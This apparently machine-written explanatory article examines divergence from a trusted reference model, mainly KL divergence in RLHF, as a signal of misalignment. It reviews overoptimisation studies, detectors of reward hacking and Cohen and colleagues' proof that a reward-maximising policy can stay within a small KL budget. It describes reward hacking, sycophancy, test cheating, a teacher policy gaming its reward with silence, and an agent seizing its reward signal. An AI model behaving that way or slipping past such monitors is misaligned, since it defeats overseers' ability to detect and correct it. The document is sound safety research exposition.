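# Divergence from a trusted reference model as a signal of misalignment

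## What it means to compare a model with a trusted reference

A reference model is one that developers trust in some stated respect and use as a standard for judging another model. Divergence is how much the two models differ, and AI developers often treat a large divergence as a sign that something has gone wrong. This approach is appealing because nobody can write down everything a large language model should and should not do, but most developers have an older or simpler model that has given them no serious trouble, and they can calculate how much a new model differs from it. Determining whether that difference is related to safety is harder.

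### Models, policies and misalignment

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far, and it writes by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. Developers first train it to predict enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web. The base model for any further round of training is the model as it was before that round, but the term usually means the model produced by this first stage. Base models are poor at conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) shows how the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continues the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Its output includes George W. Bush, a governor, a senator, an executive order and an unrelated passage about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office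 and stops.

That further training is called fine-tuning. Part of it trains the model to imitate example answers. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that scored well. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that gets a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but after many trials it learns to turn the heater on when the room is cold. The rule it learns is called a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

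Suppose the thermostat could warm its own sensor instead of the room. It would collect every point while the room stayed cold. This policy is misaligned, meaning that it tends to act against what its designers want for reasons other than lack of skill. A divergence measure is supposed to help find such policies before they do damage.

### What can serve as a reference

The most convenient reference is an earlier version of the same model. Developers keep the base model, or a checkpoint from just before the latest round of training, and any difference between it and the new model must have come from the training in between. In reinforcement learning, they commonly build this comparison into training as a penalty for moving away from the starting model. An earlier release also has a track record with real users. Developers can also use a smaller model as a trusted reference if it is too weak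 to plan elaborate sabotage, and therefore unlikely to be carrying it out.

People can also serve as the trusted reference, but only indirectly. Nobody can compute the probability that a person would write a given sentence, so developers use a model that imitates people. A base model roughly does this, because people wrote most of its training text.

None of these references can be trusted in every respect. A base model writes fluent, human-sounding prose, but some of it is abusive or false. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) say the trusted policy might be a random sample of humans, and they assume only that it avoids the particular bad outcomes at issue. For example, one can trust a stranger never to release a pathogen without trusting their advice on other subjects.

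European regulators also define a trusted reference relative to a particular risk. In July 2025 the EU issued a code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. The chapter, reproduced on the website *AI Act Documents*, defines a "safe reference model" only "with regard to a systemic risk", so a model might qualify as a reference for the risk of cyberattacks but not for manipulation. The developer must have enough insight into the model's design and tendencies, and there must be no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The model must also have passed a full risk assessment or, failing that, have been on the market before the chapter was published.

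A model's status as a safe reference can affect how much evaluation other models need. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, imagines a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku at once, demonstrates that Opus is safe and applies similar mitigations to Sonnet. If Sonnet then counts as "similarly safe or safer", the code does not require independent external evaluation for it. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another reference or meet the full requirements for the dependent model.

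### Where to look for divergence

The most direct way to compare two models is to give them the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to each possible continuation. This requires no human judgement about what the text means, but it also doesn't distinguish trivial differences, such as whether to add a comma, from serious ones, such as whether to make a death threat. The method also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, and models from different developers often do not.

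Behaviour is what the models do, such as how often they refuse a request, which of two options they pick, or whether they tamper with a test they are supposed to pass. To compare it, someone has to choose the situations and sort the responses into categories. The results are easy to interpret, but any failing that nobody thought to test for goes undetected.

A model represents an input internally as activations, long lists of numbers that it computes while processing the input. Researchers can give two models the same text and compare their activations layer by layer. A change may appear in the activations before it affects any answer. It may equally mean nothing, since activations have no labels showing what they represent.

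Anyone with an account can test a model's behaviour, but often only the developer can see its activations and full output probabilities. The EU code therefore asks developers to give their evaluation teams access to activations and logits (the raw scores a model converts into probabilities) where appropriate.

### Measuring the distance between two distributions

The standard measure for output probabilities is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes it is

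KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)]

The KL divergence from P to Q is the average of the natural logarithm of P's probability for each outcome divided by Q's, weighted by how often P produces that outcome. It is measured in nats. Cohen and colleagues interpret it as the evidence for P that an observer should expect to gain if P is producing the outputs and the observer does not know whether the source is P or Q.

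The order of the two models matters. Let one model answer yes or no with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and another with (0.9, 0.1). Measured from the even-handed model, the divergence is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats

and measured from the lopsided one it is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats.

The first figure is larger because the even-handed model often answers no, which the other model rarely does. KL from a new model to its reference measures how unusual the new model's outputs would be if they came from the reference. It gives much less weight to things the reference does that the new model has stopped doing.

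Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry. It averages the two distributions, here to (0.7, 0.3), takes the KL divergence of each from that average, and then averages the two results. In the example the two KL divergences are 0.087 and 0.116 nats, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.10 nats. It cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

That ceiling makes for well-behaved statistics, but it has a cost in safety work. Take a reference that never performs a certain action and a new model that performs it once in a thousand times. The KL divergence from the new model to the reference is infinite, because the ratio has a zero underneath. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.0003 nats. (Real language models rarely assign exactly zero to anything, so in practice KL comes out finite.)

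A model can have a low KL divergence from an imitation of a trusted reference and still diverge greatly from the reference itself. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, which guarantees that two towns close to a third are also close to each other. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, while an imitation of that person takes it 1% of the time because it cannot quite rule the action out. A new model also takes it 1% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.01 nats from the person to the imitation and zero from the new model to the imitation. But it is infinite from the new model to the person, because the new model sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

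For whole answers, the sum runs over every possible string of tokens. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) explains that nobody can calculate this sum exactly for two neural language models, because there are infinitely many strings. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling answers from the first model, computing the log ratio for each, and taking the average. This estimate is correct on average, but individual estimates vary widely and can be negative, which a true KL divergence never is. The paper improves on this method by computing the exact divergence between the two models' full next-token distributions at every position in a sampled answer, then adding up the results. This sum has the same average as the log ratio, and its variance is never larger.

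A reported KL figure may refer to one token or to a whole answer. The divergence over a whole answer is the expected sum of the per-token divergences. A model that differs from its reference by 0.01 nats per token looks almost identical, but over a 500-token answer that adds up to 5 nats, and a log ratio of 5 means that an answer is about 150 times more likely under the new model than under the reference. Cohen and colleagues advise people who fine-tune language models to think in terms of the total divergence over an answer.

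### Why a small divergence can be the dangerous one

Suppose that a reference model takes some disastrous action, say deleting a hospital's patient records, once in a million uses, and that after fine-tuning the rate is one in a thousand. Over a million uses that is the difference between one disaster and a thousand. The divergence from the new model to the reference is

0.001 ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 ln(0.999/0.999999) ≈ 0.0069 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.006 nats.

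The formula takes the logarithm of the thousandfold increase, about 6.9, and multiplies it by 0.001. Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, so it is far more sensitive to changes of this kind.

A harmless change in tone can produce a much larger divergence. Lambert prints two replies to a person panicking about tomorrow's presentation. One brusquely tells them to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other sympathises first, then suggests a practice run, a couple of main points and some rest. The advice is much the same. If the reference is brusque nine times in ten and the new model is warm nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9), or about 1.76 nats. This is about 300 times the divergence for the deleted records, and it counts only the choice of tone. Differences in wording within each tone can only increase it.

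Estimating the divergence from samples makes the problem worse. Someone who draws 100 outputs from the dangerous model and sorts them into disasters and everything else has a 90% chance of seeing no disaster. If none appears, the simple estimate of the divergence is −0.001 nats, which looks like rounding error around zero. The token-by-token method of Amini and colleagues does better because it detects a raised probability even when the model doesn't draw the token, but only if the sampled text reaches a point where the dangerous token could plausibly come next.

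A large divergence can still indicate a real problem. For example, a model that insulted every user would diverge widely from a polite reference. But an average over everything a model does mostly reflects its frequent behavior, and many of the worst failures are rare.

### Divergence as a diagnostic test

It helps to treat divergence like a blood test result, because we can learn little from its size alone. A developer picks a cut-off and flags every model above it. The chance that a flagged model is flawed depends on the hit rate (the share of flawed models that get flagged), the false alarm rate (the share of sound models that get flagged), and the base rate (the share of all models that are flawed).

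Suppose 1% of 10,000 models are flawed, and a test flags 80% of the flawed models and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 80 of the 100 flawed models and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only about 7.5% of the 1,070 flagged models are flawed. Kallner (2017), in *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, gives a similar example from medicine, with a disease that 2% of people have and a test that detects 90% of cases and correctly clears 80% of healthy people. A patient who tests positive has an 8.4% chance of being ill.

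These tests are reasonably good, but many of their alarms are false because the base rate is low. A positive result multiplies the odds that a flaw is present by the likelihood ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The test for models has a ratio of 8, and Kallner reports that laboratories commonly ask for at least 3. If one model in five were flawed, an alarm from the same test would be right two times in three, and if half were flawed, it would be right eight times in nine. Experiments often use half-and-half collections because they are convenient (Kallner's own demonstration has 2,500 diseased and 2,500 healthy cases), so the share of alarms that are correct may be much lower in ordinary use than in the laboratory.

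Lowering the cut-off catches more flawed models but also wrongly flags more sound ones. To judge a detector without choosing a cut-off, researchers plot its hit rate against its false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. This plot is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. The AUROC equals the chance that the detector scores a random flawed model above a random sound one. If two flawed models score 5 and 3 and three sound ones score 4, 2 and 1, the flawed model scores higher in five of the six possible pairings, so the AUROC is 83%. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a value well below that means that the sound models tend to diverge more than the flawed ones. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*, a 2024 review, equivalently describes the AUROC as the hit rate averaged over all false-alarm rates.

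AUROC does not account for the base rate, so a detector with an AUROC of 95% can still be wrong most times it raises an alarm if flaws are rare enough. Kallner also notes that very different curves can enclose the same area, so two detectors with equal scores may behave differently at the strict cut-offs a busy safety team would need.

Anyone who wants to read a divergence as evidence of misalignment therefore has three questions to answer.

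1. **Is the reference sound on the point at issue?** If the older model already had the flaw, a new model that inherits it will agree with the reference perfectly, and a repair will register as divergence.
2. **Does the measure cover the place where harm would show?** An average over everyday conversations includes almost nothing about what a model does with an administrator's password.
3. **What else could have caused the divergence?** New skills, longer answers and a change of tone all move a model away from its reference. So does benign drift, the change that harmless training would have produced anyway. Developers can estimate that drift by training a second copy on harmless data and measuring how far it moves.

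## Distance from the starting model when a chatbot is trained on a reward model

Developers train most leading chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people would prefer and penalizes it for moving away from the model it started as. That starting model serves as a trusted reference. Developers calculate the distance from it throughout training, so they can check whether chatbots get worse as the distance grows, and whether the distance alone is enough to tell when they do.

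### How the training works

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) divides RLHF into three stages. In the first, developers fine-tune a base model on high-quality example answers to produce the starting model, which serves as the reference from then on.

In the second stage, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, give the example of a user who asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking the latest sources, and the user prefers that answer. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, usually a language model modified to output a single score. The standard assumption is that the chance of a person preferring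 answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points makes it 95%.

In the third stage, the chatbot answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The training tries to maximise

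E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and x is an answer drawn from π. The first term is the average score. The second is the KL divergence from the new model to the starting model, multiplied by a number β that developers choose. A large β keeps the model close to home.

One reason for the penalty is that the reward model's score is only a proxy for the true reward. The reward model was trained on a limited set of answers, and it may give high scores to bad answers unlike those it was trained on. A policy that learns to give such answers raises its proxy reward while its true reward falls. This is reward hacking, which RLHF researchers often call overoptimisation.

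*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives another reason for the penalty, which would hold even if the scores were perfect. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, so it would tell the same story every time it was asked for one.

### What the best policy looks like

The objective has an exact solution:

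π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Rearranging the solution gives r(x) = β ln[π*(x)/π₀(x)] + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

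The first term is fixed. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible policy.

Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and the trained model is the posterior. On this view, training is meant to produce some divergence, since the posterior would match the prior only if the model had learned nothing from the reward.

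The size of the update depends on how much of the starting model's output the evidence rules out. Korbak and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never curse but should otherwise behave as before. If the starting model curses in 1% of its answers, removing those answers produces a divergence from the starting model of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. If the developers instead wanted every answer in a style that the starting model uses once in a thousand answers, the divergence would be ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Neither figure depends on whether the change is an improvement.

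The same formula shows how a small flaw in the reward model can come to dominate the policy's answers. Suppose that 0.1% of the starting model's answers are flattering falsehoods, and that the reward model scores them one point above all the others. The table gives the best policy for three values of β.

| β | Factor by which the odds of a falsehood rise | Share of answers that are falsehoods | KL from the starting model |
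|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.001 nats |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.5 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 nats |

Testing the reward model on ordinary answers would barely reveal the problem, because it is wrong about only one in a thousand of them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes asking experts to label a sample weighted towards answers that further training could make common. Suppose 100 distinct bad answers together make up 0.1% of the starting model's output. After 70,000 draws from the starting model, about half of them would still not have appeared. By the paper's theorem, about 1,500 draws from the weighted sample would find all 100 with 95% confidence, provided the training pressure is strong. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), corrections based on the weighted sample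 reduced reward hacking, while corrections based on ordinary output did not.

### Measuring the decline with a "gold" model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how true reward changes as a chatbot moves further from its starting model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) in place of people and defined its score as the true reward. This "gold" model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers used its choices to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised chatbots from the GPT-3 family against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

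They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly with the KL penalty switched off. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the starting model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Best-of-n changes no model weights, but it does change which answers come out, and its KL divergence from the starting model has an exact formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

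The derivation ranks all possible answers by proxy score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n answers falls at rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula. The result is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats, for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting model's average score to zero, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

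- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, at least in this setup.

Invented coefficients illustrate how the curves behave. For best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25, where d = α/(2β) = 2.5, or a KL of 6.25 nats. For reinforcement learning with α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, it peaks at about 1.48, where d = exp(α/β − 1) ≈ 7.39, or a KL of about 55 nats. At 10 nats the two methods have nearly the same gold score, about 1.16 for best-of-n and 1.17 for reinforcement learning, but the best-of-n score is already falling while the reinforcement learning score is still rising and far from its peak.

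In the real experiments, larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons were more reliable. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to unfamiliar answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

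### Why KL was a poor gauge of overoptimisation

The KL penalty surprisingly did not raise the gold score at a given KL, though it did raise the proxy score. Its effect on true reward was therefore like that of stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also describes explicit penalties as often making little difference compared with stopping at a chosen KL threshold, and the developers of some later reasoning models dropped the penalty.

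Stopping early can still help a good deal. In simulations in *InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a stronger penalty at first made training more stable and improved the results, but a coefficient above 0.001 made the final chatbot markedly worse. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured both the benefit and the harm on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, by testing whether it would abandon correct answers when a user disagreed.

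| Model | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| RLHF without penalty | 67.6% | 79.2 |
| RLHF with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 |

The penalty undid about 40% of the rise in sycophancy and about a quarter of the gain in helpfulness. That is a better trade-off than moving back along the training path would give, but the penalised model was still far more sycophantic than the starting model.

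A second difficulty is that the same KL means different things for different training methods. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, so its KL from the starting model grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Each step builds on the last, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Much of this movement may have nothing to do with reward. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a policy increase KL without affecting the proxy or gold score, while a small, well-chosen change can alter behaviour substantially. Cohen and colleagues later proved that a small KL budget can allow very bad policies. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score rather than against KL.

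Even when trained by the same method, two chatbots equally far from the starting model could differ greatly in quality if the reward model was retrained more often for one of them. Gao and colleagues calculated the expected effect of collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model during training. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances covered in each round add up, k rounds raise the final gold score by βd log k compared with one. With the invented coefficients for reinforcement learning, four rounds instead of one would raise the score at d = 7.39 from about 1.5 to about 3.5.

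The third difficulty is the most serious for anyone who wants to use KL as an alarm. KL rose steadily throughout reinforcement learning, with no unusual change when the gold score peaked, and the proxy score kept rising too. Only the gold score showed that the chatbot had started to get worse, and outside a simulation developers don't have a gold score unless they pay people to judge fresh answers. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, uses this as an example of a failure during which every routine measurement looks healthy.

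Developers could in principle use earlier training runs to decide when to stop. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest true reward at almost the same KL when trained against the same proxy. But that peak moved when the size of the proxy changed, so developers would need to calibrate each new reward model against true reward. The gold model's judgments were also perfectly consistent, unlike people's, and the researchers thought their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

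### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct alignment. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the solution for π* to give the reward. If a model π is optimal for some reward, that reward must equal β ln[π(x)/π₀(x)] plus a constant that cancels when two answers are compared. DPO therefore scores an answer by how far the chatbot's probability of giving it diverges from the reference model's. Developers can train the chatbot directly on people's choices, so that the preferred answer scores higher than the rejected one.

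Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts. They used models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged whether each model's summaries beat human-written ones. As the models moved further from the reference, their win rate generally rose and then fell, as the gold score had in 2022. Models with loose limits on KL often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data, then got worse as KL kept growing.

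Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well, so the result is stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that they follow a particular formula. The models also did not start to deteriorate at a common KL value. The smallest reached high KL values and deteriorated almost at once, whereas the largest showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO. How accurately a model ranked pairs of answers had almost no relation to the quality of the summaries it wrote, so developers could not use that accuracy to find the peak either.

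### Detectors that use a different kind of distance

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls KL "oblivious to the semantic direction of a policy shift". For example, a chatbot can become sycophantic while KL increases only slightly. The survey lists several detectors that instead examine the internal workings of the chatbot or the reward model.

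The Cluster Separation Index, which Miao and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures how far a trained chatbot's answers have moved from those of the starting model. It requires a reward model trained to discard information about an answer that does not help predict people's preferences. This reward model represents each answer as a point in a "latent space". The researchers group the trained chatbot's answers into clusters and measure the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest answer from the starting model. They multiply each distance by the number of answers in the cluster and add the results. If the centre of a 90-answer cluster lies 0.1 units from the nearest original answer and the centre of a 10-answer cluster lies 5 units away, the index is 9 + 50 = 59, and the ten outliers account for most of it.

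The index therefore still measures divergence from the starting model, but in a space that is supposed to leave out harmless differences. During one training run with an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700, when outliers appeared. GPT-4 judged most of those outliers to be overoptimised.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a statistical test. The test measures how far an answer is from the starting model's answers, adjusting for how much those answers vary in each direction, and flags it if only about 1% of the starting model's answers should be that far away. For four language models on 15 datasets, the share of flagged answers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply.

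How well outliers indicated hacking depended heavily on the choice of space and distance measure. On the one model and dataset where the researchers compared distance measures, neither straight-line distance nor the angle between activations clearly separated hacked answers from normal ones. In the latent space of a standard reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of hacking. The labels are also a weakness, because GPT-4 identified hacked answers by looking for excessive caution, failure to address the request, and repetitive or wordy text. A concise, persuasive falsehood could have passed as normal, so these results mostly concern the cruder kinds of reward hacking.

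Other detectors test the reward model directly. One method in Wang and colleagues' survey changes an answer's formatting and its content separately, then checks which change affects the score more. Beigi and colleagues trained a classifier on a reward model's activations to distinguish answers people preferred from answers a second model produced to exploit the reward model. During RLHF, they reduced the reward for answers the classifier flagged. Sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 36.4%, close to the starting model's 34.1%, and helpfulness was 78.6, almost as high as without a safeguard. The method worked less well on programming tasks where a model could cheat the tests. The chatbot cheated in 18.4% of cases, down from 56.9% with unprotected RLHF but well above the starting model's 3.8%.

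## A teacher model that learned silence within a small KL budget

Developers add a KL penalty to RLHF to keep a model from doing things its starting model would hardly ever do. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues tested how well this works by training a language model to play a teacher and rewarding it for keeping a student happy. The teacher learned to say almost nothing, even though it stayed within a strict limit on its divergence from the starting model.

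### The experiment

The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI, wrote the student's lines. The teacher's lines came from a policy that started with Mixtral's token probabilities and learned to adjust them through reinforcement learning. After each student reply, a small classifier rated the reply's sentiment from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the policy received that rating as its reward. The conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

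The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty on every token, as developers do in RLHF, but they struggled to find a strength that worked. A weak penalty made no difference once the policy had found a high-scoring strategy, and a penalty strong enough to still have an effect at that point kept the policy from learning anything. *MONA* (2025), which describes a training method for preventing reward hacking, adds that the right strength is especially hard to judge when overseers cannot detect the hacking.

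Cohen and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a budget. They capped the policy's total KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation at 10 nats in some runs and 20 nats in others. With a budget of 10 nats, the policy can always produce a kind of conversation that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 attempts.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to leave its lines empty, and the student then usually left its lines empty too. The classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned 0.5. A cheerful reply earned more, but the rewards added up over the conversation, and empty replies take up very few tokens. To use invented numbers, if 256 tokens have room for ten cheerful replies worth 0.9 each or thirty empty ones, the empty replies earn 15 in total, compared with 9 for the cheerful ones. The policy also switched from double to single spacing, which made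 room for still more replies.

Silence added most of its KL at the start, because Mixtral continues whatever pattern it finds in the text. After a few empty lines it predicts another, so from then on the silent teacher does what Mixtral would have done anyway. Suppose Mixtral would leave the first line empty once in 1,000 times, the second once in ten times, and each later line 99% of the time. Thirty empty lines then add 6.9 + 2.3 + 28 × 0.01, or about 9.5 nats, nearly all of it from the first two. In the real experiment, 10 nats was too little for the policy to use single spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used almost its whole budget moving in that direction and partly succeeded.

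The researchers retrained the policies on longer conversations of 512 tokens, which spread the same KL budget over more tokens and halved the average divergence per token. Empty lines were about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. In the invented example, another thirty empty lines would add only 0.3 nats of divergence, so a longer conversation mostly adds more silence after the switch.

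GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts and judged the original Mixtral teacher better than the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of pairs and better than the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. It preferred the 10-nat teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 82.3%. The comparison relies on one rather weak automated judge and six training runs, after the researchers discarded a seventh in which the policy had not learned to earn much reward. Still, there is little doubt from the transcripts that the policy had learned to respond to students' remarks with silence, which is clearly worse teaching than answering them.

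Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human-written conversations Mixtral was trained on has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to student remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people Mixtral imitates.

### Close to the imitation, far from the person

This is possible because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. In the earlier example, the imitation took a forbidden action 1% of the time, but Cohen and colleagues prove that improving the imitation doesn't solve the problem. If the imitation and the new model both take the forbidden action with probability ε/2, for any small positive ε, then the divergence from the person to the imitation is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε. With ε = 0.001, the imitation takes the action once in 2,000 times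 and the divergence from the person to the imitation is about 0.0005 nats, but the divergence from the new model to the person is still infinite.

Ordinary training on text that people wrote also reduces the less useful of the two KL divergences, the one from people to the model. This divergence barely increases when the model gives a little probability to something people never do. A developer who wants to rule out inhuman behaviour needs a low divergence in the other direction, from the new policy to people.

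Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, which uses differences in probability instead of ratios, is a worse measure than KL. Shifting 1% of the probability onto an action adds the same amount to the total variation distance whether the reference often takes that action or never does. They prove that under a limit on this distance, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected reward, even if the imitation is perfect. If the reward is flawed, those may be the actions to avoid. A KL limit at least rules out any action to which the reference gives zero probability.

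### Why more data hardly helps

The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could be producing a person's actions. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then raises or lowers the weights as it observes actions. No real computer can run it, but it is a standard model of extremely careful and open-minded prediction.

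Cohen and colleagues assume that the agent's reward is imperfect and that policies earning nearly the maximum are dangerous, since an agent might, for example, earn the maximum forever by seizing control of its own reward signal. They prove that a policy earning nearly the maximum can have a low KL divergence from the imitator, no matter how safe the imitated person is.

1. Take any program that might describe the person, and add an instruction to start maximising reward once some event E has happened. E must be easy to describe and must never have happened before.
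2. The instruction makes the program longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the event, the reward, how much of it to aim for, and a procedure for finding good actions. The modified program therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data about the person can change the ratio of their weights.
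4. Every program has a modified version like this. When E happens, the modified versions together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight, so the imitator gives at least that probability to the person becoming a reward maximiser.
5. A policy that certainly becomes a reward maximiser at that point therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ ln 2, or about 0.69Δ nats.

If Δ were 30 bits, the bound on the KL divergence would be about 21 nats, close to the larger budget in the teacher experiment. A real search procedure would take more than 30 bits to write down. The bound does not grow with the time the policy spends maximising reward afterwards. An agent can also imitate people until E happens without using any of its KL budget.

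The amount of training data does not appear in the bound. E must be something that has never happened, so the simplest remaining event becomes harder to describe as data accumulates. But the paper proves that this difficulty grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even after an enormous number of steps, there are later steps with very short descriptions, such as step 10^100. The researchers compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite huge datasets.

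The theorem proves that a dangerous policy exists within the KL budget, but not that training would find it. It also assumes that high-reward policies are simple to describe. The teacher experiment could not confirm this assumption. Silence probably did earn the most reward available, but it would have been a simple behaviour under any reward. The experiment does support the claims that a real language model assigns some probability to simple, inhuman behaviour and that reinforcement learning can amplify this behaviour with little KL divergence.

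A tight enough KL limit can prevent reward hacking, but it may also prevent useful learning. In one experiment in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a KL penalty learned to exploit a flawed grader in up to 49.8% of cases. A strong penalty suppressed the hacking but also kept accuracy within three percentage points of the untrained model's. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects more generally that a policy under a smaller KL limit still maximises the same flawed reward, over a smaller set of options. On that view, developers should work on correcting the reward.

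### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL limit but replacing the reference with a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda described in 2022. The imitator keeps every model of the person it imitates that is still reasonably plausible, and it gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. For example, if two models of how a clerk handles a customer's file remain equally plausible, the imitator gives each action the lower of their two probabilities.

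| Action | Model A | Model B | Ordinary Bayesian imitator | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the query | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Refer it to a manager | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Delete the file | 0% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | 10% |

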